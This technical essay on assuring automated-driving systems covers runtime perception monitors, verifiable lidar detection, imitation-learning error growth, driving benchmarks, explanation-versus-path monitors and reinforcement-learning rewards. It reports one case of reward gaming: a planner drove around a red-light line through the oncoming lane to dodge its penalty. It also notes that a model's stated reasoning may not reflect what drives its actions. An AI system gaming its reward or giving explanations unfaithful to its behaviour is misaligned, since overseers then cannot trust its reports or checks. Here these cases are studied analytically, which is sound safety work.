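Guerin and colleagues tested a pedestrian monitor in a driving simulator. A pedestrian stepped out between parked cars, and the car braked if its detector found the pedestrian in a danger zone. The monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if detected objects appeared too suddenly. The team added disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun glare across 53 runs.

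| What the team counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

When hazard was measured by detection errors, the monitor removed about three quarters of it with little loss of availability, but when it was measured by accidents, the monitor prevented only half of them and cut availability by 80%. Availability fell so far partly because the simulated car stopped for good after its first alarm, so a single false alarm could end a run. A real car could slow down and continue. Still, the comparison shows that a developer cannot treat a monitor's score on individual images as its coverage.

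In a more recent benchmark using real driving images, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) trained several monitors to predict when a standard object detector would miss something. The monitors received information about conditions such as weather, time of day, brightness and blur. The table gives their results for hazardous misses (failures to detect a car in the lane ahead) as percentages of the test images.

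| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.22% | 0.35% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 40% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 0.50% | 3% |

The neural network removed most of the hazard, but only by unnecessarily rejecting about three quarters of all images. Naive Bayes and the decision tree did little better than chance. Salvi and colleagues' own monitor, which uses readable fuzzy rules, rarely interfered but caught no hazardous misses. The team concludes that this monitor can improve safety, but these figures don't support that conclusion.

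Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor tested on the same images, but in the table the total ranges from 0.38% to 0.57%. With around 2,300 test images, that is about 9 to 13 hazardous misses, too few to rank the monitors with confidence. The poor results are still plausible, because knowing that it is a clear night does not reveal which pedestrian or car the detector has missed.

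Both benchmarks show that a developer has to measure coverage on its own car, with its own detector and fallback. Ferreira and colleagues likewise report that several methods performed poorly when researchers tested them again, despite good results in the original papers. Learned monitoring may still be useful, since neither benchmark tests the strongest ensembles or a comparison between camera and lidar on real roads.

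### The arithmetic of false alarms

A monitor that makes 10 checks a second makes 36,000 an hour. If it wrongly rejects one safe output in 10,000, it raises 3.6 false alarms an hour. Researchers often report how many errors a monitor detects when it accepts 95% of valid inputs. At 10 checks a second, rejecting the other 5% would mean 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds.

Real errors are much rarer than false alarms. Suppose the detector makes one hazardous miss in 1,000 hours and the monitor catches it. At 3.6 an hour, the monitor also raises 3,600 false alarms in that time, so nearly every alarm the car responds to will be false. If every response is an emergency stop, the monitor may well cause more crashes than it prevents.

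Vardal and colleagues suggest waiting for several high-risk inputs before raising a warning. If false alarms were independent, requiring two in a row would reduce them from 3.6 an hour to about one every 2,800 hours. But a reflection that causes one false alarm is likely to cause another a tenth of a second later, just as SMIRK's misses came in clusters. Each extra check also uses up about 1.1 metres of stopping distance at 40 km/h.

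A monitor that eases off the accelerator on the first alarm and brakes only if the evidence persists loses less of that distance. A safety case should give a separate false-alarm rate for each response.

### A detector that engineers can verify

A learned monitor is a second component whose errors are hard to predict. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) instead use a lidar detector with no learned components. They reviewed four official investigations of fatal crashes involving automated or assisted driving. In three of the crashes, the system did not detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier. In the fourth, in Tempe, Arizona, the system kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring them.

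The detector looks for anything that rises from the road. A rotating lidar sends out a vertical column of beams at fixed angles.

1. The detector assumes that the lowest beam hits the road.
2. It calculates the slope of the line from each measured point to the next one up. On a flat road, the slope is close to 0 degrees.
3. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the detector marks the upper point as part of an obstacle. It then marks every point above it in the column too.

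If two beams hit a vertical obstacle, the detector cannot miss it. Let α be the slope from the last point on the road to the first point on the obstacle. The slope from the first point on the obstacle to the second is 90 degrees. The two changes in slope are therefore α and 90 − α, and one of them must be at least 45 degrees, well above the 10-degree threshold. If only one beam hits the obstacle, the detector finds it if α is more than 10 degrees.

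The beams spread out with distance, so an obstacle must be taller to be sure of detection further away. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), an earlier paper from the same team, sets a straight line above the exact, uneven limit. The detector always finds an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least

y = kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and how it is mounted. For the roof lidar in Waymo's public dataset, the exact minimum height stays below half a metre out to 75 metres.

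### From detection range to safe speed

Once engineers know how far away the car is certain to detect an obstacle, they can calculate how fast it may drive. Let D be that distance minus a safety margin, a the braking deceleration and L the delay before braking. The car can stop in time if its speed is no more than

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Bansal and colleagues tested this in a simulator with a 32-beam lidar, a parked car as the obstacle, braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of only 0.01 seconds. The resulting speed was 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h. That speed implies a detection guarantee of about 21 metres, although the lidar's range is 100 metres. The table keeps the team's 10-centimetre safety margin but applies the formula to a wet road, with braking at 5 m/s² and a delay of half a second, as in the night-time crossing scene.

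| Lidar and air | Guaranteed range | Safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 beams, clear | 21 m | 44 km/h |
| 64 beams, clear | 75 m | 90 km/h |
| 32 beams, haze | 10 m | 28 km/h |
| 64 beams, haze | 7.5 m | 23 km/h |

The haze figures use the team's rule of thumb that haze cuts lidar range to a tenth of its clear-air value and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. In dense fog, the 32-beam lidar would reach 1 metre. Its lowest beam meets the road at 3.9 metres, so the lidar would detect no point on the road to start from, and the guarantee would no longer apply. Even in clear air, neither lidar supports 105 km/h on a wet freeway.

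While the car is driving, the safety layer compares the obstacles it detects with the objects the learned detector reports. If the safety layer finds an obstacle that the learned detector has missed, it estimates where the obstacle could be by the time the car has stopped. The car brakes if it might hit the obstacle. Once the learned detector reports the obstacle, the safety layer returns control.

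The team checked the lidar detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's dataset. Of 7,565 labelled objects that posed a collision risk, the detector passed the automatic test for 7,402. The team inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 of the failures to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the detector had split in two. They found no missed obstacles. This is encouraging, but the same vehicles and people appear in many successive frames, so the results are much weaker evidence than 7,565 separate encounters would be.

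In the simulator, the team hid the parked car from the learned detector and varied the approaching car's speed and distance. Below the calculated speed limit, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked fully from the start. Above that limit, the approaching car collided more often than one that braked immediately.

The proof covers only the detector step that separates obstacles from the road. Later steps group the points and filter out noise, and a filter could remove a real obstacle. The proof also assumes that every beam reaching a solid surface returns a signal, but rain, dust or a very absorbent surface can prevent this.

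The collision guarantee also applies only to obstacles that are stationary or moving away. The pedestrian in the dark coat is tall enough to detect at 30 metres, and lidar does not need street lighting, so the detector would probably find them. But they are walking into the car's path on a wet night, so a safety case could not rely on the theorem alone.

### Letting the safety layer use learned outputs

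Perception Simplex brakes too often because it has no information about lanes. It may stop for a car parked safely in the next lane if the learned detector has missed that car. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by letting the safety layer and the learned software exchange information.

In one approach, the safety layer sends the learned planner the obstacle its path would hit. The planner proposes a new path, and the safety layer checks it. The car brakes only if the new path also fails the check. This preserves the guarantee if the check never accepts an unsafe action and braking is always a safe option.

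The safety layer in turn relies on the learned software's lane detection. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, eases off the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores those further to the side. Safety engineers usually forbid a verified component from relying on an unverified one.

Bansal and colleagues allow the safety layer to borrow a function if it is independent of the function that the safety layer protects, meaning that neither output feeds into the other. The safety layer may not borrow anything that the learned obstacle detector depends on, because one error could then cause errors in both detectors. They also assume that obstacles are static, sensors do not fail and the verified detector works within its limits. Their main theorem is that, under these conditions, the probability of an unsafe result is zero when the borrowed lane detection is correct and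 learned obstacle detection fails.

The theorem gives no protection if lane detection fails too. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error makes the car's final action unsafe, f₂ the same probability for an obstacle error, and f₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the safety layer. When both learned functions have failed, the probabilities of an unsafe action are:

| System | Probability | With f₁ = 0.2 and f₂ = f₃ = 0.5 |
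|---|---|---|
| Learned software alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.60 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.40 |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.20 |

Suppose the learned detector misses a stopped car, and lane detection wrongly places that car in the next lane. Perception Simplex would brake, but Synergistic Simplex would only ease off the accelerator. Bansal and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because a car needs correct lane detection to drive safely anyway. Their argument is reasonable on a well-marked road, but less so in a construction zone, where cones may override the painted lanes.

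The definition of independence is also narrow. In the test system, lane and obstacle detection come from the same end-to-end model and use the same sensors. Neither output feeds into the other, but glare could still affect both. The theorem does not establish how often that happens, so a developer would have to measure it.

The team tested the exchange of lane information in a simulator, in clear daylight and without traffic. Each system made ten runs past an obstacle in each position, with the learned software set to ignore the obstacle.

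| System | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned software alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Lane information made the safety layer much less disruptive without causing a collision, though ten runs give only a rough estimate of the improvement. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, neither protected system completed the route, because each run ended when the car stopped.

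The learned model in these tests could not accept instructions about obstacles, so the team tested replanning with a different planner in another simulator. The car completed 29 of 39 runs. The team has not yet tested both directions together in one car.

### What geometry leaves out

Bansal and colleagues deliberately leave out object type, because avoiding a collision requires detecting which space is occupied, not what occupies it. Omitting object type makes the detector simple enough to analyse, and it would have avoided the fault in Tempe, where the system ignored a pedestrian because its object labels kept changing.

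But the right response to an object depends on what it is. The safety layer cannot distinguish an object the learned software missed from one it correctly ignored, so it may brake hard for a drifting plastic bag.

The opposite problem arises with hazards that don't stick up from the road. A red light, a closed lane, a police officer's signal or a deep hole can make an empty stretch of road unsafe to enter. A developer still needs learned perception, and some way of monitoring it, to detect all of these.

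Safety depends on people's intentions even when the detector has found everyone. A signpost and a person waiting at the kerb may both be stationary and outside the car's path, but the person may step into the road. The safety layer could allow for every physically possible movement, but the car would then slow for almost everyone on the pavement. To drive at a normal speed, it has to predict who is likely to cross, and Perception Simplex has no verified method for that.

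## Assuring a planner trained on human driving

Many learned planners are trained on recordings of human drivers to predict who might step off a kerb and to decide how much to slow down for them. Imitation learning is supervised learning, so a developer can test such a planner like a detector, by measuring how often it departs from what the human did in held-out recordings. This test provides much weaker evidence about a planner than about a detector, because a planner's outputs change the inputs it receives next.

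A planner's mistakes change the images it sees next, unlike a detector's mistakes on a test set. If the planner steers 20 centimetres too far left, the next camera image shows the road from 20 centimetres further left. Such positions are rare in recordings of human driving, so the planner becomes more likely to make another mistake.

### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how bad this can get. Suppose a drive has T steps, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, where 1 is as bad as possible. On recorded human drives, the planner chooses a different action from the human in a fraction ε of the steps. The argument in outline is:

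1. Until its first mistake, the planner has done exactly what the human would have done, so it is still in the kind of situation where its error rate is ε.
2. The chance that the first mistake comes at a particular step is at most the error rate at that step. Over the whole drive, these chances add up to at most Tε.
3. After the first mistake, the planner may be in situations where its error rate is unknown. In the worst case, every remaining step costs 1, for a total of at most T.
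4. The expected extra cost, compared with the human driver, is therefore at most Tε × T = T²ε.

At ten decisions a second, a 100-second drive has 1,000 steps. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected extra cost would be 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1 if errors did not compound. The bound is 1,000² × 0.0001 = 100, a thousand times higher.

The bound is a worst case. A car that made mistakes at a steady rate and never recovered from the first one would average about 48 bad steps. But error does grow quadratically in some problems. The bound also soon becomes useless as a guarantee as drives get longer. For a drive of 10,000 steps, or 17 minutes, it is 10,000, which allows every step to be as bad as possible.

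Corrective data can reduce the growth. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a method in which the partly trained planner drives and the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reaches. These answers are added to the training data, the planner is retrained, and the process repeats. If the planner's error rate is ε in the situations it reaches by itself, the bound becomes uTε, where u is the most additional loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 5 and the same numbers as before, the bound is 0.5. If even the expert could not recover, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

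The team tested this on a racing game whose track floats in space. Training on extra laps by a human expert did not stop the learned driver from falling off, because the laps were similar and contained few recoveries. With corrective data, the driver stopped falling off altogether after 15 rounds of training.

A developer cannot let a half-trained planner drift towards oncoming traffic on a public road to record how a human would correct it. One alternative is to disturb the recorded driving artificially, so that the training data include recoveries. Guan and colleagues describe an influential planner, ChauffeurNet, that was trained this way.

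In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved that training with a particular loss can limit the extra cost to growth in proportion to T. Their proof requires that the network can represent the expert's behaviour and that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Human drivers vary in what they do, and for such experts quadratic growth can be unavoidable without further conditions.

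Steering and braking are also continuous quantities, so a planner never matches the human exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, constructed stable systems in which the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the number of steps. Carrying out several planned actions before replanning helps, as does a wider spread of demonstrations. These systems are special cases, and a car may behave much better. But to estimate a crash rate from an error rate on recordings, a developer would have to know how errors grow in the actual car, which none of these theorems establishes.

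### What the recordings fail to teach

A planner can predict human braking accurately without learning what makes people brake. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a planner whose camera sees the dashboard as well as the road. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the planner can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore pedestrians. This planner predicts braking accurately on recorded drives. But when it drives the car itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it doesn't brake for pedestrians.

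An experiment in a realistic video-game city compared two planners of the same design, one of which also received the car's recent path. That planner predicted held-out human driving better, but it covered only about half as much distance as the other and averaged 6.5 collisions, against 3.4. The collision counts varied widely between runs, so they are weak evidence by themselves. The likely explanation is that a driver who is braking usually keeps braking, so a planner can predict the next action from the recent path without using information about the road.

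*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for such habits in planners that are already trained. It removes each detected object from the planner's input in turn, measures how far the path moves, and compares this with an estimate, based on position and speed, of whether the object could matter. In SparseDrive, a research planner, relevant objects influenced the path 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones, but in some frames an irrelevant object moved the path as much as a relevant one. Suppressing the irrelevant objects changed the usual error measures by less than 10 centimetres, so those measures would not have exposed the problem.

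The method's formula gives almost no relevance to a person standing still outside the car's path, so the audit could wrongly treat slowing down for someone waiting at the kerb as a bad habit.

Imitation also copies human faults. The Ross-Bagnell bound limits how much worse the planner can perform than the human driver, so a planner that perfectly imitates people who roll through stop signs will have zero imitation error and still roll through them. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) adds that human paths contain unexplained variation, which makes it harder to learn what the driver was responding to.

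Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* that NAVSIM v2, a common benchmark, does not penalise a planner for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke. This is sensible when the human crossed a line to get round a parked truck, but it also exempts careless violations that a careful and competent driver would avoid. A developer who wants a planner to meet that standard has to remove bad driving from the training data or forbid it with fixed rules. Bagnell (2024) writes in *AI Transparency* that Aurora's biggest improvements have come more often from better data than from more sophisticated learning.

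Near-crashes are scarce in recordings. At the rate used earlier, 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, a million miles of driving would contain about two crashes. Good drivers make the shortage worse because they avoid the situations the planner most needs to learn to escape. Ross and Bagnell's team saw this when they trained a program to play Super Mario Bros. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the learner got stuck whenever it was right against one. Similarly, drivers who keep a safe gap provide no examples of what to do when the car ahead is only five metres away.

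As de Haan and colleagues note, it may not be possible to put a human driver in danger to obtain these examples. Simulation can create the scenes, and Aurora uses it for rare and dangerous cases. But someone still has to supply the right response, and simulated pedestrians have to move as real ones would.

### Why recorded drives are a poor test

An open-loop test compares the planner's proposed path with the recorded human path, and the recording continues unchanged whatever the planner proposes. In a closed-loop test, usually in simulation, the car follows the planner's path, so the planner's mistakes affect the situations it must handle next.

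Wang and colleagues at Bosch collected published results for planners evaluated on both kinds of test. The closed-loop results come from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes with difficult situations. Its driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions.

| Planner | Average distance from human path | Driving score | Routes without infraction |
|---|---|---|---|
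| UniAD | 0.73 m | 37.7 | 9.5% |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 m | 52.8 | 30.7% |
| VAD | 0.91 m | 39.4 | 10.0% |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 m | 65.9 | 48.2% |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 m | 39.9 | 28.1% |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 m | 42.9 | 30.7% |
| TCP | 1.70 m | 23.6 | 7.7% |

UniAD stays closest to the human path but completes fewer than one route in ten cleanly. If distance from the human path perfectly predicted driving score, the rank correlation between them would be −1. Wang and colleagues report −0.36, but their own seven results give −0.14. Neither is strong enough to establish a relation from so few planners.

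Ordinary driving is so regular that a planner can do well on recordings without any data about the road. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a small network matched the best planners on a standard open-loop test, even though it received only the car's own motion, such as its speed and acceleration.

NAVSIM's newer scoring is a better measure than distance. It simulates the proposed path for four seconds and scores it on collisions, departures from the drivable area, and progress. Across eight planners, the combined score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive driving score. The correlation was 0.83 for the progress score alone and 0.45 for the collision score alone. The planner with the best collision score came fifth in driving score, probably because Bench2Drive penalises slow driving. A developer who needs evidence about safety therefore has to examine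 collisions separately.

NAVSIM also cannot measure how errors compound over a drive, because the planner produces only one plan and cannot revise it (*Comfortably Stuck*, 2026).

Closed-loop results remain far below what a safety case would need. The best planner in Wang and colleagues' list, published in May 2026, completed 71% of Bench2Drive routes without an infraction. These routes are deliberately hard, so the 29% failure rate does not apply to ordinary roads. *CLEAR* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark with much longer drives, all the earlier methods it compared failed every route, even with large-scale imitation learning. Fine-tuning by reward improved the results.

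*DriveZero* (2026) describes a planner that goes beyond imitation and beats the human driver's score on NAVSIM. In HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator, the planner averaged 46.6 out of 100, the best result reported. The two benchmarks use different formulas, so the difference between the planner's scores does not measure exactly how much performance it loses in a closed loop.

Closed-loop simulators simplify traffic too. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes benchmarks that reconstruct real streets and render the view from wherever the planner takes the car. In one of them, the other road users replay their recorded movements, so they do not brake for the car. The test can therefore record collisions that a real driver would have prevented. It can also miss the confusion that an odd manoeuvre by the car would cause.

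### Requirements without an object list

A requirement on a component must apply to an output. In the pedestrian-crossing example, the requirement allowed the detector to miss a person in at most one frame in five. A single network that turns images into a path produces no detections to compare with that limit. A developer can still require the car to stop, but cannot split the target among perception, prediction and planning, then test each one separately.

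Bagnell gives the example of a car that fails to move off at a green light. If the system has readable intermediate outputs, engineers can check whether it missed the light, misread its colour, predicted that another car would run a red light, or simply made a bad decision. They can only retrain an undifferentiated network on more examples and hope that this fixes the problem.

Separate outputs can also greatly reduce testing. Suppose a developer wants to cover 1,000 views of traffic lights and 1,000 arrangements of other traffic. Testing light recognition and traffic prediction separately takes 2,000 cases, while testing every combination takes a million. This reduction requires the two to be independent, and they are not when a truck hides the light. Aurora sells a system built this way, but Bagnell's argument does not depend on that.

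Some developers, such as Waymo, therefore train the network to produce readable outputs as well as a path. The developer can then set requirements for these outputs, but must also show that the path depends on them. One way to test this is to remove an object and check whether the path changes, as Guo and colleagues do.

Other developers use a trajectory checker, which checks only the path. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) mentions versions that compare an end-to-end planner's path with the predicted movements of other road users. These checkers need no access to the network, but a rejection does not show why the planner chose that path.

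### Checking the planner's reasoning against its path

Some recent planners are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and produce a path along with a written explanation, for example that the car is changing lanes because the vehicle ahead is slow. Yu and colleagues use the explanation as a specification written on the spot and check whether the path matches it.

The test used Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from Nvidia that plans 6.4 seconds ahead. People judged 150 pairs from a simulator, each made up of an explanation and a path. A third of the explanations were unreliable, mostly because they misdescribed the scene. Explanations were reliable in 61 of the 75 cases that involved keeping to a lane, but in only 16 of the 42 that involved changing lanes. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 came with a path that didn't match the explanation.

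The team built three monitors to find those 26. The simplest translates the explanation and the path into labels from a fixed list and compares them. The second gives both to a language model, with the path as a series of positions and speeds, and has it score their consistency. The third adds the car's position relative to its lane, which matters on bends. In one case, the planner's explanation described a nudge to the left, but the path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's original heading. The lane curved right, and the car had moved left within it.

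The table gives results for some of the versions. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real inconsistencies the monitor catches, and a perfect score is 1.

| Monitor | Caught, of 26 | False alarms, of 74 | F1 | Typical time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels | 9 | 13 | 0.38 | 0.002 s |
| Positions only, Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 0.61 | Not measured |
| With lane, Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 0.82 | Not measured |
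| With lane, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 0.78 | 3.75 s |
| With lane, Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.65 | 0.10 s |

Alpamayo produces ten plans a second. At 40 km/h, a car travels 42 metres during one DeepSeek check, which is more than the distance to the pedestrian in the dark coat. Jev, which chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text, almost keeps up with Alpamayo but raises many more false alarms. Waiting for two alarms in a row helps only partly. With the smallest language model tested, it raised the share of correct alarms from 58% to 88% but reduced the share of inconsistencies caught from 88% to 60%.

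A path's consistency with its explanation does not reliably indicate whether the path is safe. Of the 100 paths with reliable explanations, nine were unsafe. The most accurate monitor flagged seven of them, along with 18 of the 91 safe paths. The other two unsafe paths did what their explanations described. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, five were consistent with their explanations.

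These results also leave out the 50 plans with unreliable explanations, which included another eight unsafe paths. People had screened out those plans by hand, which nobody can do while the car is driving.

The deeper problem is that the same network produces both the explanation and the path from the same images. If it misses the pedestrian in the dark coat, it may output an explanation that the road is clear and a path that keeps the car's speed. Because the two are consistent, the monitor will not flag the error.

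The explanation may not be the real reason for the path either. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether language improves driving through causal reasoning or through new shortcuts. The answer may differ between models. Yu and colleagues cite a simulator study in which Alpamayo 1.5's stated reasoning influenced its actions, while another model's did not. A developer could reasonably let the car slow down when the explanation and path disagree, but agreement between them is poor evidence that the path is safe.

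### Writing properties over learned representations

A developer can also write requirements directly in terms of the numbers that a learned encoder produces from an image. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, propose a formal language for this. An engineer supplies reference images of a situation, such as a car too close to a barrier. The encoder turns each one into a list of numbers g, and turns the current camera image into a list z. The property "too close to the barrier" holds if

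min ‖z − g‖ ≤ ε

where the minimum is over all the reference images and ε is a threshold. Temporal logic then combines such properties over time, for example "never too close to the barrier" or "reach the exit, and after that the parking bay". The monitor needs no object list.

The threshold determines how often the monitor fails to recognise that the property is true. To set it, the team runs the system n times and records the largest distance at which the property was true in each run. The threshold is the kth smallest of these distances, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. With 99 runs and α = 0.1, k is 90. In a new run under the same conditions, the monitor then has at least a 90% chance of recognising every moment when the property is true.

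In a simple simulated navigation task, the monitor detected 93% of goal arrivals with this method, compared with 83% with a threshold chosen for the best F1. The share of detections that were correct fell from 87% to 79%. On recordings of real robot arms, the monitor with an F1-based threshold reached an average F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.39 for a vision-language model. Kapoor and colleagues did not test the monitor on road driving.

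The guarantee holds only while conditions match those of the calibration runs, so a new city or a different season could break it. The problem of the missing specification also returns when an engineer chooses the reference images. A few images may be enough for one particular barrier, but expressing "pedestrian ahead" requires images that represent all pedestrians.

The method also depends on the encoder producing different numbers for different situations. In one of five robot recordings, the monitor got the order of events wrong because the encoder produced similar numbers for different stages of the task. If an encoder produces similar numbers for an empty wet street at night and the same street with a person in a dark coat, no threshold can separate them.

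## Assuring a planner trained by reinforcement learning

Recordings of good drivers contain few near-crashes, but reinforcement learning lets a planner learn from many crashes in simulation. The planner also learns from the situations that its own driving leads to, which largely removes the problem of compounding errors within the simulator. However, the developer has to define a numerical reward for good driving and build the simulator.

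### When a risky gap is worth taking

At each step of training, the planner chooses how to steer and accelerate, the simulator advances the scene by a fraction of a second, and a formula calculates the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the network so that actions followed by high total reward become more likely. A simple driving reward gives points for progress, a large penalty for a collision and a small penalty for harsh braking or acceleration.

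Suppose a robotaxi is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. Its planner loses 1 point for each second it waits, 1 point for accelerating hard, and C points for a crash. It can wait six seconds for a long gap, or accelerate hard through a short one with a 1% chance of a crash. Waiting scores −6, and taking the short gap scores −1 − 0.01C on average.

- If C is 100, the short gap scores −2, so the planner learns to take it.
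- If C is 1,000, the short gap scores −11, so the planner learns to wait.

Even with the higher penalty, the planner will take any short gap with a crash risk below 5/C, or 0.5%. If it encountered one such gap per mile, each with a risk just under 5/C, the penalty C would have to be about 2.6 million to match the US rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. A penalty that large makes training difficult, because one rare crash outweighs millions of ordinary steps and the planner may learn to hardly move.

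Published rewards use much smaller penalties. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained planners on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy one. Reaching a waypoint earns 0.25 points. At the highest penalty setting, hitting another vehicle at 10 metres per second deducts 2 points, which is what the planner earns from eight waypoints, or about 40 seconds of driving. The crash also ends the run, so the planner loses its later rewards too, but none of these values comes from a safety target.

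Discounting also reduces the weight of distant penalties and rewards. With a discount factor of 0.92 per step, a penalty 30 steps ahead counts for only 8% of its value. Discounting can also make a planner less likely to wait at a long red light, because the reward for getting past it is too far off to count for much. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, limited red lights to 10 seconds in training for this reason. They report that their planner still waited at the longer lights it sometimes met in tests.

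### Errors that replace the human example

An imitation planner makes errors in situations where there are few recordings or the human drove badly. A planner trained only by reinforcement learning has no recordings to copy, so its errors come from the reward, the simulator and the simulated road users.

Sisask and colleagues found an error in how their reward handled traffic lights. Their simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction, and the reward penalises a car for crossing that line. The planner sometimes avoided the penalty by using the oncoming lane to drive around the line. It did this in about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the team inspected.

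The other 84% came from a mismatch between the training simulator and CARLA, the widely used simulator in which the team tested the planner. CARLA also counts a violation if the light turns red after the car has crossed the line but before it has fully entered the junction, while the training simulator did not count these cases.

The reward omitted some rules entirely, including giving way to pedestrians, and the planner stopped for only 39% of those waiting at a crossing. When the pedestrian was already walking across, the planner stopped in 14% of cases, passed behind them in 71% and drove across in front of them in 15%. An imitation planner would at least have had examples of people stopping for pedestrians.

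The planner also learned from the simulated drivers to expect cooperation. In 63 tests, two cars approached a junction or roundabout on a collision course, one of them from a side road where it had to give way. The same planner drove both cars, and they never collided. But in 59% of the tests, the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the give-way line changed the outcome only once. The planner had learned to avoid collisions with copies of itself without learning the give-way rule, which a human driver on the main road would expect the robotaxi to follow.

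### How developers use it

Waymo trains its planner in a loop with a simulator and a learned "Critic", which evaluates the driving. The planner receives rewards or penalties for its actions in simulation. In a second loop, the Critic flags poor driving in the driverless fleet's records, Waymo generates better alternatives as training data, and the Critic checks in simulation that the problem is gone. In August 2026, Waymo said the Critic examines millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of miles in simulation.

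A learned critic can penalise faults that are hard to write as a formula, such as an awkward merge, but the reward then becomes another learned component that needs assurance. Waymo warns that without a good critic, the planner risks "grading its own homework". Its planner, simulator and Critic all derive from the same foundation model, which makes a common-cause failure possible. If that model represents some hazard badly, the simulator may leave it out and the Critic may not detect that the planner does not account for it. Waymo's separate onboard validation layer could still catch the resulting path.

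Like Waymo, PlusAI uses reinforcement learning. Its *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using the method to train driverless trucks for rare combinations of events, such as a hesitant driver on a ramp, another drifting out of lane and a third braking hard. Neither company gives figures that would let an outsider separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the rest of the system.

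### Combining imitation with a reward

An early large experiment came from Waymo's own researchers. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second scenes. Their training objective was

expected total reward + λ × (average log-probability of the human's actions)

where λ sets the weight of imitation. In familiar scenes both terms guide the planner. In scenes unlike the recordings, it has mainly the reward to learn from. The reward covered only safety. It penalised the planner for coming within a metre of another road user or of the road's edge, and left ordinary driving style to imitation.

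A separate model ranked the scenes by how likely an existing Waymo planner was to crash or nearly crash in them. The table shows results for planners trained on the hardest 10% of scenes. A failure is a collision or a departure from the road. In closed-loop imitation, the planner learns to match human behaviour while driving in simulation.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to human |
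|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop imitation | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Combination | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The combination cut failures in the hardest scenes by 38% compared with closed-loop imitation. Across all scenes it was no better, and the car made less progress. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance with little effect on safety, but a large reward made safety worse, as in the left-turn example.

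Some of the measured failures occurred because the replayed traffic could not react to the car. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of the combined planner and found that in 15 of them, a replayed road user hit the car after the car left the recorded path, compared with 6 of 40 failures for closed-loop imitation. Testing with replayed traffic can therefore count safe driving as a failure because it differs from what the human driver did.

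The newer CLEAR results mentioned earlier also favour adding a reward to imitation.

### Self-play

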